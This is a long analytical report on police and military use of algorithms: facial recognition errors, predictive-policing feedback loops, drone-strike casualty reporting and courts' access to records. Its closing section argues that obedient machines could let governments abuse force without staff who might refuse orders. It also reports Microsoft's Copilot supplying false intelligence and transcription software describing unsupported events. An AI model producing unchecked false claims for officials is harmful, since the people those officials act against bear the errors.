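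Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. If half the people who passed the cameras were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more about once in 18 years. If a quarter were Black, it would do so about once in 2,400 years. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the disparity is without knowing what share of the people who passed were Black. The National Physical Laboratory found a clearer disparity in software that British police used for retrospective searches. At one setting, the rate of false identifications was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

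The benefits are easier to see here than for retrospective searches in the United States. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues that a ban would have prevented police from arresting more than 900 wanted people in a year and from learning how to use the technology safely. Cameras in south London identified David Cheneler, a registered sex offender whom a patrol officer could hardly have recognised among thousands of strangers. He was walking with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order, and was jailed.

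The arrest figures do not show how many of these people police would have found anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved in other work. They show that false alerts can be rare when police control the cameras, the watchlist and the threshold. A false alert also usually delays a person for minutes rather than months, but that depends on officers being willing to believe the person. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, after a false alert, and kept asking for his fingerprints after he had shown them identity documents.

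Use of the technology is growing. According to Crow's Nest, Merseyside Police plans to use it in Liverpool with Home Office money, and the Metropolitan Police has started a trial in which 100 officers use facial recognition on phones. Officers choose whose face to scan with a phone, so the results will depend on whom they find suspicious as well as on the software. Phones may not match the low rate of false alerts from fixed cameras, because the lighting, the database and the threshold can all differ.

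### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents already use phones this way on a large scale. The news site 404 Media revealed their app, Mobile Fortify, in 2025, using leaked emails. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with government photographs, including those from border crossings. It can return a name, a date of birth, a nationality and any deportation order. In a lawsuit in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Even one wrong result in 1,000 would mean about 100 errors.

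The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, has defended the app as a lawful way to check identity and said the app uses a high matching threshold. A quick and accurate check could spare a citizen without papers hours in detention. But according to an internal department document, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

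The main danger is that agents may trust the result too much. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had told his staff they treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an agent could even ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was an American citizen. If agents do this, someone who is wrongly matched cannot correct the error on the spot with the best evidence they are likely to have.

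The search also lacks most of the checks that failed to protect Williams. There is no separate examiner, and the agent who takes the picture can decide within minutes whether to detain the person. In Oregon, agents scanned a woman they had already handcuffed, and the app returned different names from two photographs, so at least one name was wrong. If the agents had taken only one photograph, they would not have had that warning.

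## Crime predictions that shape their own evidence

Crime forecasts are harder to check than face matches, partly because police collect much of the evidence for a forecast in the places they patrol because of it. Officers on patrol see offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as street drug dealing. Those offences enter the crime database, which the software uses to make its next forecast. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

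### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose a city has two districts, Eastgate and Westgate, with the same amount of crime. Police used to spend more time in Eastgate, so 60 of the last 100 recorded offences come from there and 40 from Westgate. The city buys software that divides 100 patrols a month in proportion to the records, and each patrol finds one offence. In the first month, 60 patrols find 60 offences in Eastgate, and 40 find 40 in Westgate. The totals are now 120 and 80, which is still 60 to 40. After ten months they are 660 and 440, so the error is the same size but eleven times as much data appears to support it.

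If all the patrols go to the district with more records, the error grows. Eastgate then has 80 per cent of the records after one month and 96 per cent after ten.

Anyone with the patrol logs could find the mistake by dividing each district's offences by its patrols, which gives one offence per patrol in both. But outsiders rarely get such logs. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that only two of 38 American police departments gave its journalists data on when officers had patrolled the predicted areas.

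*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for offences recorded in one district and black balls for offences recorded in the other. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds an offence, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The simplest version assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate and that all records come from patrols.

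When crime is equal in both districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. The average outcome is the share it started with, as in Eastgate. A city that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones will usually end up within ten percentage points of 60 per cent red. If it starts with only six red and four black, the share could end up almost anywhere. There is then a one in four chance that the district with fewer records will eventually get most of the patrols.

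When crime is unequal, the result is more extreme. If a visit finds crime 11 per cent of the time in one district and 10 per cent in the other, the first should get about 52 per cent of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them. This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if the two districts started with equal records, their combined records would have to grow to about 17 billion times the original number before the district with more crime got 90 per cent of the patrols.

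The feedback loop develops faster if crime rates differ more between areas or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimated drug crime rates for two areas of Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more drug crime, although that area's fair share of patrols was 57 per cent.

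One proposed remedy works much like dividing offences by patrols. If police go to a district 90 per cent of the time, the software should ignore 90 per cent of what the patrols find there. This depends on patrols finding crime at its true rate everywhere, so it would fail if officers searched people more readily in one district than in another. The model behind the remedy also leaves out deterrence, which would weaken the feedback loop because patrols that prevent crime find less of it.

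### Oakland and Baltimore

The best-known simulation of the loop came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016. They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading American product, to drug offences that Oakland police had recorded. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for a human rights statistics group, reports that the algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates from health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

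Two separate problems contributed to this result. The first was the old records, which produced a racial disparity even when the simulation assumed that extra patrols led to no extra arrests, according to the American Mathematical Society. The second appeared when Lum and Isaac added arrests in the targeted places, and the algorithm predicted more and more crime there.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that drug crime was useful for the test because health surveys measure it independently of the police. This is a good reason to choose drug crime, but it also makes the Oakland study close to a worst case, because drug users seldom report themselves and the records therefore depend heavily on where officers look. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study also used none of PredPol's actual forecasts.

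Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated policing in Baltimore to compare forecasting software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Hot-spot policing produced feedback loops too. Over 300 simulated days, the forecasts were fairer and more accurate on average than hot-spot policing, but their bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the feedback loop sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods. A police force that gives up the software may therefore still have a feedback loop, and nobody can tell which residents it will affect without examining the city's own records.

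### When victims call the police

The loop is much weaker for crimes that the public reports. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that victims and witnesses typically make about 80 per cent of crime reports, and police on the scene about 6 per cent.

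Suppose that residents of the districts with 10 and 11 per cent crime rates report offences at the true rate, and that the software gives their reports the same weight as crimes found by patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the district with more crime then gets 53.6 per cent of the patrols in the long run, instead of all of them. That is only slightly more than its fair share of 52.4 per cent. In Eastgate and Westgate, where crime is equal, such reports would slowly bring the records back towards an even split. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, however, PredPol's more complicated algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

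Crime reports can also be biased for reasons unrelated to patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which Akpinar and others simulated crimes in Bogotá, then removed some to match how often victims in each district reported crimes to the police. Forecasts marked fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true level of crime. Residents who report less because they distrust the police could therefore get less protection.

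Crime records are hard to correct for underreporting because reporting does not vary consistently with race or income. The Markup cites a 2012 US government finding that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than White and richer ones. Other research has found that racially mixed communities are less willing to report. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. This could show an auditor where to look, but it cannot measure how much crime is missing from the records.

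### Trials in Los Angeles

The best evidence in favour of forecasts comes from trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent between 2011 and 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested the algorithm that PredPol sold, which was based on an earthquake model. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked boxes 150 metres square on a map, usually 20 per shift. In three Los Angeles police divisions, a random draw decided which map officers would use. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

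In one division, on days when officers were not using the algorithm's map, its boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1 per cent, and random boxes would have contained about 1 per cent. Patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent across the three divisions.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), a more cautious follow-up by some of the same researchers, put the reduction with the analysts' maps at 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers added that their estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Several researchers on the 2015 study also had a financial stake in PredPol, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an evidence review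 by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The review also describes an independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which tested a different model and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Brantingham and colleagues mainly asked whether the forecasts had led to biased arrests. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', roughly in line with the higher crime there. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise, and the racial mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'.

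This is reassuring about forecasts that use the public's reports of theft and burglary. But the trial could not reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two maps alternated at random within the same division and anything officers found with one map entered the records used to make both.

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. The city's police inspector general had found too little data to show that the software reduced crime.

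### Unused forecasts in Plainfield

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. The Markup compared 23,631 of the company's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

Most of the forecasts had to fail, because the software made about 80 a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that the software performed badly. Even in the Los Angeles division where the algorithm clearly beat the analyst, only 46 crimes occurred in the roughly 4,680 boxes it marked on days when officers used the analyst's map, or about one per 100 boxes. A fair test would compare the software's boxes with the same number placed by an analyst or at random.

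Plainfield's more basic problem was that the police apparently ignored the forecasts. The department had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year, but officials told The Markup that they never used the system to direct patrols. However, Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

None of the other 37 departments The Markup asked could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. National associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors could not recall a trial that followed from a forecast. An officer may go to a street because of a forecast, but the arrest report will usually describe what the officer saw there, so a court may have no reason to ask about the software.

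Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, took over its engineers and customers but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

### Chicago's list of people

Person-based forecasts create a different kind of loop. In March 2013 Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at high risk of gun violence. The first model identified people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with a co-arrestee of such a victim. It was therefore designed to predict homicide victims rather than perpetrators.

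*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group.

One possible explanation, according to the police, was that they looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. This turned a list of potential victims into a source of suspects, and each arrest would then seem to confirm that the person had belonged on it. Saunders and colleagues also consider a more favourable explanation, that the list helped detectives solve shootings. Arrest counts cannot show whether it did, because an arrest does not show that the person was guilty.

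The model did identify people at unusually high risk of being murdered. Within a year, 0.7 per cent of those on the list were murdered, compared with 0.003 per cent of residents without a criminal record. But the list included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, and the police had no clear plan for protecting the people on it. District commanders mostly told officers to contact them. More than two-thirds of the presentations that researchers observed at police management meetings did not mention the list at all.

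Chicago police told Fortune (2016) that the programme had "evolved greatly" since the version in the study. It had also grown, and R Street reports that by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention. The city ended the programme in 2019. The city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders, including children, and sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night. In a 2024 settlement the office acknowledged violating residents' constitutional rights, paid four of them $105,000 and agreed never to run such a programme again.

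Targeting a few high-risk people can still work. In focused deterrence, police warn them directly while other organisations offer jobs, treatment or other help. R Street cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found that such programmes reduced violence.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

American police have largely abandoned stand-alone prediction products, according to R Street, but prediction continues inside larger packages. SoundThinking includes it in a wider set of tools, and real-time crime centres combine information about places and people from many sources. A council that once voted on whether to buy a crime forecast may now see forecasting only as one function in a long contract. The New York Police Department's Patternizr is narrower and helps analysts find burglaries, robberies and thefts that the same person may have committed.

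Some departments use forecasts to change places instead of sending more patrols. Risk terrain modelling is a method for finding features of a place that attract crime. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots, and local organisations turned some of these into housing or well-lit green space. This also weakens the feedback loop, because such changes don't add arrests to the data as extra patrols do.

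Researchers have mapped more than 70 AI tools that police use in England and Wales. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, describes a database that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police built with information on over 90 per cent of Bristol's population, including mental health records and free school meals. Their models gave risk scores to adults and children. The authorities used two of the models for years before finding their scores "inaccurate" and "not fit for operational use" and withdrawing them.

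Avon and Somerset Police said it had an ethics group to review such systems. A 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified any model with potential ethical issues. The group could review a model only after the people who built it had identified a potential issue.

The European Union has banned some forms of individual crime prediction since February 2025, but the ban does not apply to British police. Britain has instead created a body called Police.AI to examine police systems. Cardoso argues that Police.AI needs the power to regulate them.

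Anyone with the right records can compare a burglary forecast or a risk score with what happened later. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this is much harder when a language model summarises intelligence or assesses a threat in prose. The text can mislead even if every sentence is true, and a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model produced its answer. They recommend that police stop using language models operationally until there is adequate evidence about their safety.

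Their argument is strongest for open-ended text. Police can check a language model's yes-or-no forecast against events, but prose is harder to check and spreads more easily than a score. In 2025 West Midlands Police banned supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Cardoso reports that the intelligence behind the ban included false information from Microsoft's Copilot, which officers had not properly checked. Once such a statement is in a police file, a later reader may think an officer established it, and another model may include it in a new summary.

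### A score as the reason for a stop

In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. A hunch is not enough. Ordinary stop and search in Britain also requires reasonable grounds. A predictive score usually doesn't measure whether a particular person is involved in a crime, even though it seems more objective than a hunch.

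The developers of Chicago's list reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, some as victims. That is a very high rate, but spread evenly over the period, it comes to a chance of about one in 1,900 for each person on any given day.

The chance is even smaller when the prediction is about a place. The algorithm in Los Angeles caught about one crime per 100 boxes. If 100 people walk through a box during a shift, each has about a one in 10,000 chance of committing the predicted crime. Such figures may be a good reason to patrol a street, but they give almost no reason to suspect any particular person walking down it.

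Officers can combine a forecast with what they see. American courts allow them to count a "high-crime area" as one factor in reasonable suspicion. An officer in a marked box who sees a man turn away from the patrol car may treat this as evasion, though it would mean little elsewhere. If the officer searches him and finds drugs, a new offence enters the database and the box looks well chosen. If the officer finds nothing, no crime is recorded, so the failed search is missing from the data for software trained only on crime records.

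Supporters can reply that officers acted on hunches long before they had software, and that nobody could audit a hunch. With scores, a supervisor could compare how often officers find anything in stops inside and outside the areas the software marks. This would be an improvement, but only if officers record every fruitless stop and say when a score influenced them.

Courts have only begun to consider the problem. R Street points to *United States v. Curry*, in which officers were patrolling part of Richmond, Virginia, because of recent shootings. They heard gunfire and stopped several men walking nearby. Data about past crime had put the officers within seconds of a real shooting, but in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against the stop because they had no specific reason to suspect the man they searched, beyond his being nearby.

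An exception in British law lets police search people without grounds to suspect them individually. Under section 60 of a 1994 public order law, a senior officer who expects serious violence can authorise such searches in an area for a limited time. A forecast of violence could help to justify the authorisation. Dixon (2025), in *Suspicion by design*, an opinion piece for the campaign group StopWatch, claims that police already cite AI "risk maps" in place of individual grounds for suspicion. Dixon does not identify a particular search where this happened, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

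A judge could disregard a score and ask whether the officer's other reasons would have justified the stop. In the case of the woman an officer pulled over on a road trip in September 2025, the judge would ask what the officer had noticed about her apart from the flag on her driving pattern.

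## What courts, legislatures and victims are not told

Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can question the actor, and a forum cannot ask about a search or a strike it has never heard of. A judge, for example, can ask what an officer noticed apart from a software flag only if the judge knows there was a flag. Courts, legislatures and victims lack this information for four main reasons. Governments classify military and intelligence operations. Companies keep the workings of their products confidential. Police and prosecutors leave searches out of the files that defendants see. Sometimes nobody makes a record, so even a court or legislature powerful enough to overcome secrecy has nothing to obtain.

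### Counting deaths in the drone campaign

In 2002 the United States began using armed drones to kill suspected militants outside its recognised war zones, and for about a decade officials rarely discussed the strikes in public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the first official death toll in July 2016. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* covers 473 strikes from January 2009 to December 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It reports 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. Independent organisations' estimates for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

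The government gave reasons for the gap. Its analysts had video from before and after strikes, intercepted communications and informants, so they might know that a man whom a local newspaper called a farmer belonged to an armed group. The government also said that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. ODNI denied that officials treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and said the range included people whose status was too uncertain to call them combatants.

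These explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not test them because the summary gave only totals. It did not name the countries, which probably included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, according to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016). An organisation that had recorded a family's deaths could not find out whether the government had counted the family members as fighters or missed them.

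The count of non-combatant deaths depends heavily on how officials classified the dead. They counted between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants. If they misclassified one in ten of these, non-combatant deaths would number more than 300, well within the range of the independent estimates.

President Barack Obama also ordered annual reports. According to the American Society of International Law, they had to give the number of strikes outside active war zones and the resulting deaths of combatants and non-combatants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) lists 53 strikes. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that the government counted one non-combatant death that year and found no discrepancy with credible outside reports. Yearly figures may therefore narrow the dispute, although officials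 decided which outside reports were credible.

The Trump administration published no such report for 2017, and in March 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement, which the White House called superfluous. A separate law still required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties from its own operations, but that law did not cover CIA strikes.

### Judges and legislators

Courts have mostly declined to examine drone strikes. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda, sued to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, ruling that the father had no standing to sue on his son's behalf. He also ruled that the choice of targets was a political question for the president and Congress, a conclusion he called "somewhat unsettling".

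An American drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011, and another strike two weeks later killed his 16-year-old son, also an American citizen. The family sued again. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer found that al-Awlaki's estate had a plausible constitutional claim, but dismissed the case because she thought courts should not award damages against officials for such decisions. Neither judge ruled on whether the killings were lawful. In the first case the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which can keep evidence out of court, but Bates did not need to decide whether it applied. Both cases ended before the government had to present its evidence.

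In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a similar suit by relatives of two Yemeni men, one of them an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but added that congressional oversight of the strikes was "a joke".

Legislators often have less access than their security clearances suggest. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the laws giving them access to secrets often also bar them from examining particular ongoing operations. The researchers propose that oversight bodies receive prompt notice of deployments, but at most one of the six could lawfully receive it. The study is about autonomous cyber weapons, but such legal limits could also keep a committee from examining an air campaign while the committee could still change it.

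The researchers also draw on an older distinction in political science between "police patrols", in which legislators regularly inspect an agency, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because patrols take more resources. But fire alarms work badly for drone strikes abroad, since the victims' relatives cannot vote in American elections and may not know which agency fired the missile.

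### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew followed a Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it. Officials said they had stopped an Islamic State bomber. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous".

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other people, including seven children. Journalists from The New York Times reconstructed his day from security cameras and interviews, and found that he had been loading water containers rather than explosives. A week after they published this, the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

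An Air Force inspector general then blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike, but found no violation of the law. He also disclosed that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. The Pentagon promised the family compensation, and in December 2021 it decided not to punish anyone.

The public therefore got an explanation and a finding, which is more than the Pentagon has provided about Minab, but no one involved faced consequences. Even the explanation depended on where Ahmadi died, a capital city full of cameras and foreign reporters who could reach his house within days. If the same mistake had happened in a remote part of Yemen, the first official account might have stood.

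### Face searches missing from police reports

American police often don't disclose that they used facial recognition to find a suspect. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face searches. Officers often wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means", or credited a witness. In Evansville, Indiana, police attributed an identification to a man's tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. The detective who sought a warrant for Randal Reid, the Georgia man who later won a settlement from a Louisiana sheriff's office, swore that a "credible source" had suggested him, but the source was facial recognition software.

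In Coral Springs, Florida, the police department attached an instruction to every facial recognition search result: "Please do not document this investigative lead." A senior officer told The Washington Post that the department would reveal the source if anyone asked in a criminal case, but a defence lawyer has no reason to ask about a search that is not in the case file.

Several police departments have defended not disclosing facial recognition searches by saying that a match is only a lead and that officers do not list every database they consult. But a search can affect later evidence, because a witness may pick the same lookalike as the software. A defense lawyer who does not know about the search cannot explain this to the jury or ask who else was on the candidate list, and can only suggest that the witness has a poor memory.

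Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that undermines a witness. American courts disagree about whether this rule covers facial recognition searches. Prosecutors may not know about the searches themselves. Miami's chief prosecutor told The Washington Post that police had not informed her office about them in the vast majority of cases.

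### What New Jersey courts require

The best-known ruling on disclosure concerns Francisco Arteaga, whom police accused of robbing a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. A state intelligence centre found no match for a still from the shop's video and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, which suggested Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from sets of photographs, although one had not been there during the robbery.

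Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the facial recognition software's name, source code and error rates, any edits to the photograph, the full candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused to order the eleven items that prosecutors had not handed over. Three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed this decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). They reasoned that if the software had found the wrong man, the witnesses had no chance to pick the real robber, who might be among the other candidates. The judges still allowed prosecutors to use the witnesses' identifications.

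The New York police declined to provide the information. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not supply it, largely because the search took place in another state. Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to a reduced charge so he could go home to his children, and still says he is innocent. The ruling may have helped others, as a fellow prisoner told Arteaga it was the reason for his own release. But public defenders told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still not handing over such information.

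In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule but gave it more authority in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant recognised a man in video from a nearby street and knew him by his nickname, and police ran the man's Instagram photograph through a face search. No witness identified Miles as the gunman. His photograph ranked eighth out of ten in one search, and five pictures of him took the top five places in another.

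Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. The court unanimously disagreed and ordered them to identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, and to show how police had used them. It said defendants should receive such basic information in most cases, but must first show a "particularized need" to obtain source code and other trade secrets.

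This is a sensible compromise. In the wrongful arrests whose details are public, the known problems were mostly poor photographs, lookalikes and missing checks, which a defence lawyer can find without reading any code. Enforcing the rule may be harder. The State Police told Miles's lawyers that they had no record of a request in his case, and the state public defender's office said it was unclear where the search results had come from. The New Jersey Supreme Court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if prosecutors cannot produce the information.

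Ohio courts are considering a related question in the case of Qeyeon Tolbert, the Cleveland murder suspect. *State v. Tolbert* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025) quotes the detective's sworn statement that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. The detective did not mention facial recognition. The facial recognition search had returned eight photographs, only two of them of Tolbert.

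The appeals court sent the case back, without approving this wording, because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective had misled the court deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of his statement justified the search. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the judge found in January 2026 that the statement contained deliberate or reckless falsehoods and that the rest did not justify the search. The judge again excluded the evidence, including a handgun, and prosecutors appealed. They have an argument, because detectives had watched a man with the gunman's build, clothing and walk leave the area where the gunman had fled. If the detective had described the facial recognition search accurately, he might still have got the warrant without putting a murder case at risk.

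### Company secrets

Commercial confidentiality sometimes reinforces police secrecy. The Washington Post obtained contracts in which Clearview AI, whose software produced the Tolbert results, tells police not to use its results as evidence or in any court filing. The Cleveland report carried a similar notice and an instruction not to share the report outside the agency. Such terms usefully warn police not to rely on a match alone, but they also give officers a reason to hide the match from a judge, who needs to know how weak it is.

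*AI in Law Enforcement*, published by the privacy campaign group EPIC, points to exceptions for trade secrets in American laws on public records and evidence. Residents may therefore be unable to learn which tools their local police use. Biometric Update's *Questions about AI police surveillance stretch down the supply chain* summarises an essay by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that manufacturers also shape policing through product design, for example by deciding what makes a body camera start and stop recording. A company can therefore determine whether a recording exists before a police chief decides who may see it.

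Courts can protect companies' legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their software without keeping defendants ignorant. New Jersey judges can let a defence expert examine code under an order not to disclose it. Idaho went further in 2019 for software that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial will reoffend or miss court. According to EPIC, the software's developers cannot use trade secrecy as a defence, and defendants can review the calculations behind their scores. In Arteaga's case, the obstacle was a police department in another state rather than a trade secret.

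### Drones sent to emergency calls

Police drones create many new records that the public rarely sees. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop or docking station when someone calls the emergency services, and often arrives before a patrol car. The video can prevent mistakes. In Chula Vista, California, which started the first such programme in 2018, drone video showed that a man reported as armed was holding a cigarette lighter.

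American drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in sight, so these programmes need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency granted roughly 1,400 waivers between 2018 and late 2025, several hundred of them under a simpler process it introduced in May 2025. By 2026 the programmes had spread far beyond the first few cities, and local rules had not always kept up. Crow's Nest lists a report that police rules in St. Louis do not specify how long to keep drone footage.

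In 2021 Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked Chula Vista for a month of its drone video. The city refused. It argued that California law exempted all the footage from disclosure as investigative records, and that blurring faces would take too much staff time. Its concern about privacy was reasonable, since a drone can film back gardens and people in distress. In December 2023 a state appeals court rejected the blanket exemption, and the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

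The appeals court allowed the city's police to withhold video that belongs to an investigation or shows officers checking whether someone has broken the law. They cannot automatically withhold video of other calls, such as a stranded motorist or a roaming mountain lion. Police can therefore keep back much of the footage that would show how they treat suspects.

Flight records have been more useful to outsiders. Chula Vista publishes its records, and in 2024 the magazine WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 flights. It found that drones spent more time over poorer neighbourhoods, and that about one flight in ten had no stated purpose and did not match an emergency call. Outsiders could not do a similar analysis of everything officers see from patrol cars.

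### Can logs make police more accountable?

Supporters of these systems can argue more broadly from such cases that software makes police decisions easier to audit. An officer who acts on a hunch leaves no record of it, and may later remember better reasons for a stop than the real ones. Software can record who ran a search, when, with which image and at what threshold. Search logs can also expose abuse by the police, because they show who looked up which number plate. Crow's Nest describes documented cases in three departments of officers misusing number-plate databases for unauthorised searches or personal tracking.

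The argument holds if the system records enough, the agency keeps the records, an outsider can obtain and check them, and the person affected learns of them in time to object. Police often fail to meet these conditions. New Jersey judges upheld a drink-driving conviction even though the breath-testing device's data was gone. Each recalibration of the device erased it. Even a complete log of a face search may not show how long the analyst looked or why they rejected the other candidates. People can learn from a public register that their police force owns a system, but not that an officer used it on them.

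Someone also has to review the records. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera video in a year-long trial in London. Officers said that prosecutors were often unable to view it. The Metropolitan Police then planned to buy about 20,000 cameras. At the same rate, these would produce about 300,000 hours of video, which would take about 170 people working full-time for a year to watch.

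Software could review some of the footage. Mustafa and Husain tested several systems on 27 published police videos. In 13.6 per cent of cases, the best system overall described events that the recordings did not support, and it attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong speaker. They argue that police should use such software only if people can trace each claim to the footage, see where the system fails and contest its output.

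In Colorado, a 2022 law requires police to disclose face searches, and records from the city of Arvada show that its police have done so every time. In Miami, which had no such rule, police kept detailed logs of 2,500 face searches, made in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. The Washington Post found that only one in 16 of those arrested, about a dozen people, had learned that police used the technology. In some cases police had used it only to find the social media accounts of someone they already knew, so the logs do not prove that all 186 people were identified through face searches, but prosecutors could use them to find cases to check. When journalists gave prosecutors a list of the cases, the prosecutors promised to disclose more in future but would not commit to reviewing all the old ones.

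## Force without people who could refuse an order

Journalists learned of Mobile Fortify from leaked emails, of Lavender from Israeli intelligence officers, and of many failures before the Minab strike from people who knew about the internal inquiry. Courts and legislatures often need such insiders to learn that a program or failure exists. Rulers also need people inside the government to carry out orders to arrest or kill. If machines took over enough of this work, a government that now avoids answering for individual mistakes could commit much larger abuses without needing anyone who might refuse.

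### The argument from refusal

The argument has four steps:

1. Repressing a population takes many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants.
2. Some of these people refuse orders, leak them or desert, and rulers who expect this hold back from giving certain orders at all.
3. Machines can do the same work, and they will obey.
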